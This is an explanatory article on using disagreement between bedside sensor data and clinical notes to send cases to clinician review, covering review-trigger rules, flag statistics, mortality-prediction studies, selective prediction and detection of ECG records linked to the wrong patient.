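# Disagreement between sensor data and clinical notes as a trigger for human review in clinical AI

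## Signals, notes and what a disagreement between them can mean

Clinical AI systems often use more than one kind of data, or modality, about a patient. For example, a program that estimates the risk of death or sudden deterioration may use both heart rates from a bedside monitor and notes written by nurses and doctors. Sometimes two modalities support incompatible statements about a patient at a given time, or lead to clearly different estimates of risk. This is called a cross-modal disagreement. Designers can use it in a review trigger, a rule that determines when a case goes to a person. Under a human-review fallback, the system then withholds or suspends its own output and a clinician decides.

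Hsieh (2026), in *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care*, gives a hypothetical case from an emergency department. A cardiac monitor displays a fast heart rate, but the nurse feels a much slower pulse. The nurse re-examines the patient, checks the monitor's waveform, asks about medicines and refers the discrepancy to a specialist. The fast rate is a monitoring artefact, and the slow pulse is real and consistent with the patient's use of a type of glaucoma drug that can slow the heart. If the nurse had trusted the display, staff might have treated the patient for a fast heart rate.

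The second account could instead be a written note. In an invented example (Hsieh gives no numbers), a nurse types "pulse 48, regular, feels dizzy" at 14:10, and a program reads the record at 14:40, while the monitor shows 140. The program cannot feel the pulse again, and nothing in the record shows whether the nurse counted it at 14:10 or counted it at 13:30 and typed it later. The main argument for sending such a case back to the bedside is that everything that helped Hsieh's nurse settle the matter began there.

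### What each kind of data records

A physiological signal is a measurement that a device takes from the body. Electrodes on the skin pick up the heart's electrical activity for an electrocardiogram (ECG). A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and derives pulse and oxygen saturation from the light that gets through. Devices sample an ECG hundreds of times a second, and software computes the heart rate on the screen by finding and counting the beats in the trace. The trace can be bad because the patient moved or an electrode came loose. Even when the trace is good, the software can mistake the tall wave after each beat for another beat and display double the true rate. Calibration errors are harder to spot because the signal looks clean while its value is off. *Multimodal Wearable Biosensing Meets Multidomain AI* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists movement and gradual electrode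 drift among the main disturbances in wearable sensors.

Charted measurements are the values in the structured record, whether a device sent them or staff typed them in. Staff commonly chart vital signs about hourly in intensive care and every few hours on an ordinary ward. Not all charted values come from sensors. In *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) fed their prediction models charted heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a clinician's score for how a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves. The same nurse may have recorded both that score and the nursing note it is compared with, so the two may not be independent. Charts also contain typing errors and wrong times, and once someone accepts an artefact into the chart, it looks like any other value.

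The clinical narrative is the free text in nursing notes, physicians' notes and written test reports. Staff add to it perhaps once a shift or once a day, and a test report usually appears once. It holds much that no sensor measures, such as dizziness, pain or the reason for stopping a drug. Its typical fault is being out of date. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied progress notes in one intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, and found that copied text grew from 42% of resident physicians' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A single reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes against medication records, radiology reports, laboratory values and signed orders. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). Omissions made up 61% of the errors, 28% contradicted what had been done, and 11% had once been true but no longer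 were. One copied plan was to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, because a blood oxygen measure had improved. By the time of the note, the measure had fallen and the patient was back on the drug.

This count also limits what a disagreement trigger can catch. A program that compares statements cannot detect omissions, because there is no statement to compare. That leaves 201 of the 521 errors, or 39%, and the published examples mostly concern drugs, orders and scans rather than vital signs. The physical examination, where a pulse would normally appear, contained copied text in 76% of the notes, yet the reviewer recorded no errors there. A likely reason is that the previous day's examination leaves little independent record to check the note against.

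Copying also repeats errors across notes. According to *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, roughly half of the text in the records it analysed duplicated other text word for word. If a wrong pulse is copied into five notes, they still contain only one observation, and a program that counts five could favour the notes over a correct sensor.

### Five explanations for one conflict

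In the record with 48 in the note and 140 on the monitor, the sensor may be wrong, as in Hsieh's case. To check, the reviewer feels the pulse, inspects the waveform, reseats the electrodes and, if possible, compares a second device. How often the sensor is at fault varies with the device and the signal. Once the reviewer has confirmed an artefact, they need to mark the charted value as one, or the next prediction will use it too.

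The note may be wrong because of a typing error or text copied from the previous day's note. In that case, the reviewer counts the pulse, checks with the note's author if they are still on shift, and adds a dated correction. It also helps to check whether later notes repeat the error and whether anyone started treatment because of it.

A third possibility is a linkage error, in which one patient's data end up in another patient's record. For example, a monitor may still be assigned to the bed's previous patient. The sensor data and the note can both be accurate in that case, so neither a signal quality check nor a careful reading of the note will reveal the error. The reviewer compares the wristband with the name on the monitor and the identifiers in the record, and stops using the doubtful data until they match. The reviewer also has to find the other patient, whose record may lack a result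 or contain a wrong one.

A disagreement can also mean that the patient has changed since the nurse wrote the note. This may be the most urgent case, and it is easy to dismiss. If the patient's heart rate has nearly tripled in half an hour, a reviewer who closes the flag with "note out of date" has explained the discrepancy but ignored the change in the patient. The right response is to assess the patient now, treat if necessary, and write a new note.

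Finally, the sensor data and the note may both be correct but measure different things. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, some beats are too weak to produce a pulse at the wrist, so an ECG can correctly count far more beats than a nurse who takes the pulse there. The reviewer can check for this by listening to the chest while feeling the wrist, and should record the explanation so that the same pair of numbers does not raise a flag every hour. Neither record needs correcting, but the gap between the two counts may matter for treatment.

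An artefact and a real deterioration can look identical in the record, such as a reading of 48 followed by one of 140, so in a conflict like this the bedside check comes before the search through the paperwork.

### From a sentence to a decision

The software first extracts a claim from the text, turning "Pulse 48, regular" into a variable, a value, a patient and a time. Clinical notes are easy to misread at this step because they also contain numbers that aren't current measurements. "Call if pulse above 120" is an instruction, and "pulse in the 50s at home last week" is history. A misreading produces a false disagreement, and the reviewer will find nothing wrong with the sensor, the note or the patient.

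Sensor data and notes must also be aligned in time, which is hard even between sensors. Liu and colleagues distinguish devices that are on the same body but keep separate clocks from devices that share a clock or a system of time stamps and correct for delays in the body's response. A note's timing is less precise than either, since it may be filed hours after the observation. The designer therefore has to choose a window for how far apart a sensor reading and a note can be and still be compared. A narrow window excludes most notes, but a wide one includes many patients whose condition changed between the reading and the note.

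Comparison can then be very plain. Let *h*ₛ be the heart rate from the signal, perhaps the median over five minutes so that a brief burst of artefact does not count, and *h*ₙ the rate in the note, with times *t*ₛ and *t*ₙ. A simple rule flags the case when

|*h*ₛ − *h*ₙ| > *d* and |*t*ₛ − *t*ₙ| ≤ *w*.

With a tolerance *d* of 20 beats per minute and a window *w* of 30 minutes, the rule fires in the example because the difference is 92 beats per minute at exactly 30 minutes.

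Alternatively, one model can estimate risk from the signals and another from the text, and the program can measure the gap between the two estimates. This depends on fusion, the way the system combines its modalities into one prediction. Late fusion combines the outputs of separate models, so their estimates can be compared. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications* found that most studies of longitudinal clinical data fuse earlier, by joining numerical encodings of each modality and training one model on the result. Such a model does not produce separate estimates. A gap between risk estimates is also weaker evidence than a factual contradiction, because the two models may differ only in how much information each one had.

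A difference above the threshold need not go to a person immediately. The trigger can also require that the difference persist, that the signal be of decent quality, and that resolving the disagreement would change the patient's treatment. Cases sent for review should go to someone who can get to the bedside, with the waveform, the sentence from the note and the times of both on one screen.

While it waits for review, the system can withhold its output, show it with a warning, or keep the last output from before the conflict. If the output was going to be a warning of deterioration, withholding it removes the warning from a patient who may really be deteriorating. The monitor's own alarms have to keep running throughout, and an unanswered case needs a time limit after which it passes to someone else. Studies tend to test one or two of these steps, and success at one is not evidence of success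 at the others. Accurate extraction, for example, is no evidence that a clinician will act on the flag or that a patient will be better off.

### Whether hospitals already do this

Liu and colleagues describe the whole process as if it were in routine use. "In practice", they write in their review, deviations between current signals and historical clinical expectations are detected, weighted by signal quality and recency, and "escalated for human adjudication when clinically significant". They cite no source for this statement. The preceding sentence, on uncertainty-aware fusion and workflows that include a clinician, has four citations, one to a broad survey of multimodal medical AI and three to works that present prediction models.

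Soenksen and colleagues trained 14,324 models on hospital records, and those that used several data sources outperformed comparable single-source models by 6 to 33%. For each patient, they reduced every series of measurements to summary statistics, such as the mean and maximum since admission, averaged the encodings of long reports, and joined everything into one list of 4,845 numbers. A contradiction between one sentence in a note and one hour of heart rate data would probably be lost in this process. Their method doesn't check whether the sources agree or refer any cases to a clinician. *EHR-KnowGen* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines notes, clinical events and laboratory results to generate diagnoses. *Attention-based multimodal fusion with contrast for robust clinical prediction* (2023) presents a model for patients with one missing modality.

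These citations support the statement that researchers combine modalities, but not that any hospital escalates conflicts, which would take an audit or a report from a deployed system to document. The same review later places clinician review and override in "an ideal deployment scenario", so it is safer to read the earlier sentence as describing an ideal too.

### Missing data and unsure models

A missing modality and a conflicting one call for different responses. *Attention-based multimodal fusion with contrast for robust clinical prediction* describes a model that takes structured measurements and text, and reports tests on six prediction tasks, both with and without the patients who lacked one of the two. If there is no text, relying on the measurements is reasonable, because nothing contradicts them. If both are present and conflict, dropping one means deciding which is right without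 checking. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, also treats missing data as a normal condition of clinical work, and asks that evaluations test whether a system detects and contains discordant inputs. A missing reading can also create a false disagreement, as when a disconnected sensor stores a zero instead of a blank.

Low confidence also differs from disagreement between sources. Selective prediction lets a model answer only the cases it is surest of and defer the rest. If the signal model puts a patient's risk at 0.9 and the text model puts it at 0.1, their average is 0.5. A borderline patient whom both models put at 0.5 has the same average without any conflict. A fused model that has learned to rely on the monitor may return 0.9 for the first patient, and selective prediction will accept that answer as confident. Deferring on low confidence alone therefore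 misses some conflicts and sends clinicians many cases that contain none.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Three ratios describe how well a trigger works. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 cases of which 20 contain a real problem.

| | Real problem | Sound case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the trigger flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real problems (18 of 67, or 27%). The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which here is 73%.

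The review load is the number of flagged cases that staff must examine in a given time. If the 1,000 cases arrive in a day and each flag takes five minutes to review, 67 flags take more than five and a half hours.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common real problems are. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of cases with a real problem,

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

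If *p* falls from 2% to 0.2% and the trigger stays the same, the share of flags that mark a real problem drops from 27% to about 3.5%, or roughly one in 29. So many false flags can lead to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less after seeing many of little use.

All of these figures also depend on what the evaluators count as a real problem. If they count only errors in the data, a patient whose heart rate has truly tripled since the last note is recorded as a false positive.

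## Vital signs against notes in models that predict death in intensive care

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) describes a late-fusion system for intensive care. One model uses 17 charted variables from the first 48 hours of a stay, another uses the notes from the same hours, and each estimates the probability that the patient will die in hospital. The researchers counted the patients whose two estimates fell on opposite sides of 50%, and how many of them died. They did not test disagreement as a trigger for review, but their counts can be used to estimate what such a trigger would catch and miss.

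### Two estimates and a combined score

The patients come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. The study covers stays of at least 48 hours with at least one note. It used 10,978 stays for training, 2,435 for validation, and 2,448 for testing. About 11% of the test patients died in hospital.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network, processes the measurements hour by hour and carries information forward. ClinicalModernBERT, a language model adapted to clinical text, handles the notes. The researchers trained it further to predict death. Its input is the patient's notes joined end to end, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

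The system converts each model's probability *p* into log-odds:

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and 0.1 becomes about −2.2. After putting both sets of log-odds on a common scale, the system combines them with a logistic regression fitted to the validation patients:

combined log-odds = *b* + *w*ᵥ*z*ᵥ + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ.

The subscript v stands for the vital signs and other measurements, and n for the notes. The weights *w* set how much each source counts, and *b* is a constant. For any patient, the two products show how far each source moved the combined score. The system also reports their relative sizes as percentages, but these ignore direction, so a split of 60 to 40 could mean that the sources moved the score in the same direction or in opposite directions.

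A separate label records the direction. It is "agree low" if both models' probabilities are below 0.5, "agree high" if both are above, and "conflict" if one is above and the other below.

Combining the measurements and notes helped a little. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC was 0.855 with the measurements alone, 0.876 with the notes alone and 0.891 with both. Averaging the two probabilities did as well, at 0.893.

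### What a conflict flag would have caught

The percentages and mean scores below come from Bakumenko and colleagues. The numbers of deaths are our calculation from them.

| Label | Test patients | Died | Deaths | Mean combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree low | 1,929 (78.8%) | 3.8% | 73 | 0.044 |
| Conflict | 394 (16.1%) | 27.9% | 110 | 0.311 |
| Agree high | 125 (5.1%) | 66.9% | 84 | 0.674 |

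If every conflict had gone to a clinician, staff would have made 394 reviews and seen about 110 of the roughly 267 patients who died (41%). They would have made about 3.6 reviews for each of these deaths, compared with about nine if they had picked patients at random. On these figures alone, conflict looks like a useful trigger for review.

A conflict flag would have missed about 73 deaths, more than a quarter of the total, because both models gave those patients a low risk. Another 84 deaths were among patients both models rated as high risk, and the system would presumably have shown that risk without a conflict flag.

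These are counts of patients who died, not of patients whom a review would have helped. Some deaths in intensive care are unavoidable, and some of those counted here may have happened weeks after the 48-hour mark. The study doesn't report that anyone read the 394 records to find out why the scores differed, so it doesn't show how many conflicts came from a faulty sensor, an outdated note or another patient's data.

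### The same effort spent on the highest scores

The conflict group's death rate is high partly because its combined scores are high. They average 0.311, about seven times the average among patients with two low estimates. A hospital that wanted to review patients likely to die could start with the highest scores. A fair test of the conflict flag would compare it with that rule at the same number of reviews.

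Bakumenko and colleagues report precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) for several models at a cutoff of 0.5. We calculated approximate counts for each rule from those figures and the number of deaths.

| Patients sent for review | Reviews | Deaths among them | Reviews per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models conflict | 394 | 110 | 3.6 |
| Logistic regression score above 0.5 | 167 | 103 | 1.6 |
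| Simple average above 0.5 | 254 | 139 | 1.8 |
| Notes model alone above 0.5 | 485 | 181 | 2.7 |
| Either model above 0.5 | 519 | 194 | 2.7 |

A plain threshold on the simple average finds 139 deaths in 254 reviews, while the conflict flag finds 110 in 394. Extending the threshold to 394 reviews, by adding the next patients down the list, could not lower its total. At equal load, the threshold is therefore clearly better for finding patients who will die.

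The average score also separates patients within the conflict group. This matters because the threshold's advantage over the flag may come from the 125 "agree high" patients, and staff probably already know that these patients are very ill, so reviewing them may change little. By definition, all 125 have an average above 0.5 and no "agree low" patient does. Subtracting the 125 from all patients above 0.5 leaves about 129 conflicts, of whom about 43% died, compared with about 21% of the 265 conflicts with a lower average. A reviewer with time for only a third of the conflicts would do better to pick them by score.

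The flag might still add information to the combined score, because it distinguishes conflicting estimates from two moderate estimates that give the same score. It would be useful if patients with conflicting estimates were more likely to die than others with the same score, or if review changed their treatment more often. The study doesn't include that comparison, but its group averages suggest that the flag would add little, at least for predicting death. In the conflict group, the combined score averaged 31.1% and 27.9% of the patients died. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in 394 patients. The average score was also close to the observed death rate in the other two groups.

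The remaining reason to use the flag is that it might catch errors in the data, which a risk score is not designed to find. A wrong heart rate can produce an ordinary combined score. To test whether the flag catches such errors, researchers would need to sample cases with similar scores, some with conflicts and some without, and have clinicians check the records without knowing which cases had conflicts.

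### Why the notes model usually gave the higher risk

Of the 394 conflicts, 360 had a high estimate from the notes and a low one from the measurements, and 34 had the reverse. Much of this imbalance probably comes from the cutoff the study chose, so it does not by itself show that notes indicate danger earlier than vital signs do.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 30% of the patients it puts at 30% die. Before correction, the notes model overestimated risk badly. It put about 485 test patients above 50%, and only 37% of them died. The measurements model put about 159 above 50%, and 60% of them died. (The appendix table with these figures has its column headings in the wrong order, but only one reading of it fits the counts of conflicts.)

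Bakumenko and colleagues also fitted a line that converts each model's log-odds into log-odds that match the observed deaths. In the form

corrected log-odds = *a* + *cz*,

the notes model has *a* = −1.468 and *c* = 0.921, and the measurements model has *a* = −0.326 and *c* = 0.873. At the dividing line *z* is 0, so the corrected value is simply *a*. A raw probability of 0.5 from the notes thus corresponds to a real risk of about 19%, while the same 0.5 from the measurements corresponds to about 42%.

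A "high" raw output therefore means a very different risk in each model. If both models, once corrected, give a patient a 30% risk, the raw output is about 66% from the notes and 36% from the measurements, so the system labels the patient a conflict even though the corrected risks are the same. Patients with a real risk between 19% and 42% are especially likely to get the label this way, and the 27.9% death rate among conflicts falls inside that range.

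The overestimation explains the direction of the imbalance and probably most of its size. The exact share is unknown because the published figures don't include a recount after correction. For the notes model, a real risk of 50% corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.83. Raising its threshold to that level would remove some patients with high notes estimates from the conflict group, but it would also add some who are now "agree high", because only their measurements would still put them above the threshold.

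The researchers removed most of the notes model's overestimation with isotonic regression, a simple correction that replaces each score with the death rate seen at similar scores in the validation data. A conflict trigger should compare the corrected probabilities and should probably require a minimum gap between them. A single cutoff of 50% would count estimates of 49% and 51% as a conflict and estimates of 2% and 45% as agreement.

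Phrases that raised the notes model's estimate included "poor prognosis", and those that lowered it included a planned transfer to a less intensive unit. Both are conclusions that staff had already reached. When the notes estimate is high and the measurements estimate is low, the trigger may be sending clinicians a concern that they wrote down themselves. A high measurements estimate with reassuring notes is more likely to alert them to a risk they hadn't recognized. By subtraction, about 12 of the 34 patients in this second group died, compared with about 98 of the 360 in the first, but 34 patients are too few to show that the difference is real.

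### How independent the two sources are

The measurements in this system are not raw sensor readings. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the vital signs as verified by nurses and recorded about once an hour. The database has waveforms from bedside monitors for only some patients, and the mortality models don't use them. A brief artefact that a nurse noticed would probably not have been charted, so these results are weak evidence of how well a comparison with notes would detect a bad signal.

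Staff judge some of the 17 variables themselves, including capillary refill (the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed) and four entries from the Glasgow Coma Scale. When the same nurse charts these variables and writes the note, the two models may agree only because both use a single observation.

The system also fills gaps in the measurements, using steps from the public benchmark in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017). These steps divide each stay into hours and keep the last value in each. An hour without a value gets the previous one or, if there is none, a preset "normal" value, which is 86 for heart rate and 118 for systolic blood pressure. If staff stopped charting a patient's blood pressure at hour 30, the model would receive the same pressure for each of the next 18 hours. A note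 from hour 40 about falling pressure would then seem to conflict with stable measurements, although staff had charted none since hour 30.

The benchmark includes markers showing whether each variable's hourly value is real or filled in, so a model can learn to give filled values less weight. Filling matters less for variables that staff chart often than for those that need a blood sample, such as blood pH. According to *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024), most of the continuous variables in this benchmark task have about 42 readings per 48-hour series. A review trigger could use the same markers to ignore conflicts that depend on filled values, and the reviewer's screen should show which values are real.

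The timing of the notes is even less precise. Since the system joins all notes from the 48 hours into one document, a worrying admission note can outweigh a later note that the patient has improved. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) adds that note times in the MIMIC databases record when each note was filed. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) uses a format better suited to comparison, in which every entry keeps its own content, time, modality and patient. A program could then compare each note with the measurements from the hours around it. Finding the sentence responsible for a gap between two risk scores would still require checking individual statements.

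### Deferring when the model is unsure

Bakumenko and colleagues leave the option of withholding a prediction to future work and suggest basing it on the uncertainty of each case, an approach called selective prediction. A designer chooses a measure of uncertainty *s* and a limit *τ*, and the model answers when *s* ≤ *τ* and defers to a clinician otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Lowering the limit reduces coverage and sends more cases to clinicians, who receive one case in ten at 90% coverage.

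A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Entropy is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 at 0.3 or 0.7, and to 0.33 at 0.1 or 0.9. A limit of 0.61 therefore defers patients with a predicted risk between roughly 30% and 70%. In a yes-or-no task, this rule simply defers the predictions nearest to 50%.

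Such a rule, applied to the combined score in the mortality study, would defer many of the conflicts, whose scores average 0.311, and let the model answer nearly all the cases with two low estimates, whose scores average 0.044. It would therefore miss largely the same deaths as the conflict flag, because the combined model made confident but wrong predictions for most of the 73 patients who died despite two low estimates.

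Researchers often judge selective prediction by selective AUROC. They defer the most uncertain 1% of patients, then 2%, and so on up to 99%. Each time, they compute the AUROC on the remaining patients, and then they average the results. If uncertainty predicts error well, the average should be higher than the ordinary AUROC.

When deaths are rare, selective AUROC can fall even when the model correctly defers a patient who will die. Suppose that, among eight patients, the two who die have risk scores of 0.45 and 0.05, and the six survivors have 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02. The scores rank 8 of the 12 possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.67. Deferring the three patients with scores nearest to 0.5 sends one of the two dying patients to a clinician, as a safety mechanism should. But among the five patients who remain, the scores rank only 2 of 4 pairs correctly, and the AUROC falls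 to 0.50. Selective AUROC measures only how well the model ranks the cases it keeps, but the cases it defers also matter when evaluating a review trigger.

### Training a model to be unsure about mismatched data

A model that combines its modalities early has no separate risk estimates to compare, but a designer can still look for mismatch between the encodings, the lists of numbers that represent each modality. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) uses this idea in a method called MedCertAIn, which pairs charted measurements with chest X-rays and predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The method uses no clinical notes, so its results bear on disagreement between modalities in general, and only indirectly on sensors and text.

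The method measures mismatch with cosine similarity. For two encodings **a** and **b**, this is

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Encodings from two unrelated networks would not be comparable, so the researchers first trained the networks together, using contrastive learning. This method moves the encodings of one patient's measurements and X-ray closer together and moves those of different patients apart. Low similarity then means that the X-ray is unusual for a patient with those measurements.

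Low similarity between the two encodings is a much weaker notion than contradiction. A patient with failing kidneys and clear lungs might well have an unusual pair of encodings even though both sources are right. The researchers call low similarity a proxy for disagreement, and they don't report checking the selected patients for real conflicts.

To select the mismatched patients, they set a threshold

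*t* = mean similarity − *v* × standard deviation,

with *v* between 1 and 2, and took every training patient below it. That gave 862 patients, 19% of the 4,485 in the training set. To these they added a corrupted copy of each of the 4,485 training cases. They corrupted the measurements by adding noise, removing the start of the series or reversing it in time, and they cropped, flipped, blurred or inverted the X-rays. The result was a set of 5,347 examples on which the model ought to be unsure.

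The model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each internal weight instead of a single value. Training rewards it for predicting deaths correctly and penalizes it for confident predictions on the 5,347 examples. For a new patient, the trained model produces a probability, computes its entropy and defers if the entropy is above the limit. It does not compare the patient's vital signs with the notes, so a mismatch can affect the decision only through what the model learned about mismatch in training.

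The researchers tested several versions on 1,242 patients. The ordinary model is MedFuse, an existing network that encodes the two types of data separately and then joins them.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| Bayesian version, no special examples | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| With mismatched pairs alone | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| With random corruption alone | 0.832 | 0.841 |
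| Full method, with both | 0.835 | 0.857 |

Deferring cases made the ordinary model perform much worse on the cases it kept, but made the full method perform slightly better. Mismatch between modalities contributed little to the improvement, however. Adding only mismatched pairs to the Bayesian version raised selective AUROC by 0.038, while adding only random corruption raised it by 0.130. Using both raised it by just 0.016 more than corruption alone. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains from similarity as "modest".

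The comparison is somewhat unfair, since there were five times as many corrupted examples as mismatched ones, and a better encoder might pick out real contradictions more reliably. But a version that used corrupted examples and the measurements alone, without X-rays, reached a selective AUROC of 0.807, which is consistent with the ablation. Most of the benefit of this training was therefore available without a second modality.

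The choice of baseline also makes the full method's gain look larger. DrFuse, another existing network for the same two modalities, reached a selective AUROC of 0.785 without any of this training, so the gain over it is 0.072 instead of 0.198. On one of two calibration measures, the full method did somewhat worse than ordinary MedFuse, with an average error of 4.3 percentage points against 3.2.

Results also differed by age group, which the average does not show. In patients over 60, selective AUROC was 0.863, above the ordinary AUROC of 0.832. In patients aged 18 to 45, it was 0.723, well below the ordinary AUROC of 0.824, and patients aged 45 to 60 showed a similar pattern. The method still beat MedFuse in every group, but for patients under 60 the model ranked the remaining cases less accurately, on average, than it ranked the full set.

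### Conditions for which deferral fails

In a second paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) reported broader problems with deferral. They again paired measurements with chest X-rays from intensive care, but had models identify 25 conditions instead of predicting death. Averaged over the conditions, MedFuse had an AUROC of 0.739 and a selective AUROC of 0.705. Selective AUROC was also lower than AUROC for DrFuse, for MeTra (a third combined model), and for models restricted to one modality.

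The averages combine conditions for which deferral had very different effects. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes and affected 8% of the training patients, MedFuse's AUROC of 0.856 fell to a selective AUROC of 0.560, close to guessing. For diabetes with complications (12%), it fell from 0.855 to 0.676. Deferral worked as intended for some more common conditions, raising AUROC from 0.792 to 0.842 for heart failure and from 0.761 to 0.804 for acute kidney failure, each of which affected about a third of the patients. Ordinary AUROC would have misled a hospital about where deferral works best, because among these four conditions it was highest for acute cerebrovascular disease.

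MedFuse, which combines measurements and X-rays, has an average selective AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.625 for measurements alone and 0.643 for X-rays alone. Its drop from the ordinary AUROC is also smaller than the drop for measurements alone. These averages don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that combining modalities makes selective prediction substantially worse. The results support a narrower claim, that combining modalities improves predictions without making the model's confidence a safe basis for deferral.

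The researchers attribute the failures to poor calibration among patients with the rarer conditions. MedFuse's overall calibration error for acute cerebrovascular disease was below 1 percentage point, but among patients who had the disease it was about 51 points. Part of this gap arises because the second figure covers only patients with the disease. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk and ten of them turn out to have the disease, its calibration is perfect, yet among those ten every prediction looks like a confident mistake. The second figure therefore reflects both poor calibration and the ordinary difficulty of distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't.

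Rarity can also lower selective AUROC, as in the example with eight patients, and the paper notes that the measure collapses when very few patients with the condition remain. The fall for acute cerebrovascular disease therefore partly reflects a problem with the model and partly the way the measure works. A report would be more useful to a hospital if it gave the number of patients with the condition whom the model defers and the number it keeps and gets wrong, at the coverage the hospital can manage.

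One attempted remedy was to give errors on rare conditions more weight in training, which raised MedFuse's average selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764, above its ordinary AUROC of 0.742. But the gains varied a lot between conditions and were rarely statistically significant for any one of them. Overall calibration error more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.9 percentage points. A limit on uncertainty that works for heart failure may be useless for stroke, so a hospital would have to test and set it separately for each condition.

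## Electrocardiograms matched with the wrong report

The studies of mortality and deferral assumed that staff had filed every measurement, note and X-ray under the right patient. A linkage error puts one patient's data into another's record. In *SHIFT-M3*, Khan and Siddique (2026) built a small program that looks for such errors in ECG records by comparing two texts about a tracing. It caught almost all the complete mismatches they created, but it also flagged 87% of the pairs in which both texts came from the same patient at different visits.

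### How an ECG gets into the wrong record

Staff usually link an ECG to a patient at the bedside. *Improving ECG Services at a Children's Hospital* (Osei, Gates and colleagues, 2015) describes staff scanning the barcode on the patient's wristband with a reader on the ECG cart. In an emergency, they can type the identifiers instead and correct them later. A mistake at this step stays with the tracing. Gow, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released about 800,000 tracings from a Boston hospital in *MIMIC-IV-ECG* and matched them to patients by the record number stored on the machine. If someone had chosen the wrong patient on the machine, the number would still have matched a record, but the record would have been the wrong patient's.

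NHS England's *Risk of associating ECG records with wrong patients* (2014) describes a case in which someone pressed "copy" instead of "start" on an ECG machine, and it reprinted the previous patient's tracing. Staff labelled the printout with the details of the new patient, who underwent an unnecessary procedure and had a further complication.

Such a printout can show no visible sign of error. The tracing can be a clean recording of a real heart, and the name and number on the label can be correct, even though the tracing and the label belong to different patients.

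How to find the error depends on whether the report was separated from its tracing. If a report is attached to someone else's tracing, the two may contradict each other. If staff file both under the wrong name, the tracing and report still agree, and any contradiction is with the rest of that patient's record.

### Two texts and one score

The experiment uses data from *MEETI* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 784,680 ECGs based on the Boston tracings. Each record contains a short report and a longer interpretation by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

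Khan and Siddique's program uses only these two texts. It turns each into a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are frequent in that text and rare in others. The lists cover 500 words for the interpretations and 325 for the reports. The program ignores word order and drops common English words. Standard lists of such words usually include "no" and "not", so "no atrial fibrillation" may produce the same weights as "atrial fibrillation".

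Two small neural networks, one for each kind of text, convert the weights into encodings of 128 numbers. For an interpretation with encoding **a** and a report with encoding **b**, the conflict score is

*s* = (1 − cos(**a**, **b**)) / 2.

The score runs from 0 for encodings that point in the same direction to 1 for opposite ones. The program flags pairs that score above a threshold. Khan and Siddique set the threshold at 0.131 (a cosine of about 0.74), the score that 5% of correctly matched validation pairs exceeded. This method requires no known examples of errors. Correct pairs averaged 0.067.

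Training relies mostly on a contrastive loss, a penalty computed on 128 records at a time. With *d*ᵢⱼ as 1 minus the cosine between interpretation *i* and report *j*, the penalty for record *i* is

*d*ᵢᵢ² + max(0, 0.5 − min *d*ᵢⱼ)²,

where the minimum is over all the other reports in the batch. The left-hand term pulls an interpretation towards its own report, and the right-hand term pushes away the closest wrong one.

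A swap loss pairs each interpretation in the batch with another patient's report and penalizes conflict scores below 0.5. For patients with repeat visits, a temporal loss penalizes high scores between an interpretation from one visit and a report from another. Another loss, for classifying ECGs as normal or abnormal, trains a separate part of the network and has no effect on the conflict score.

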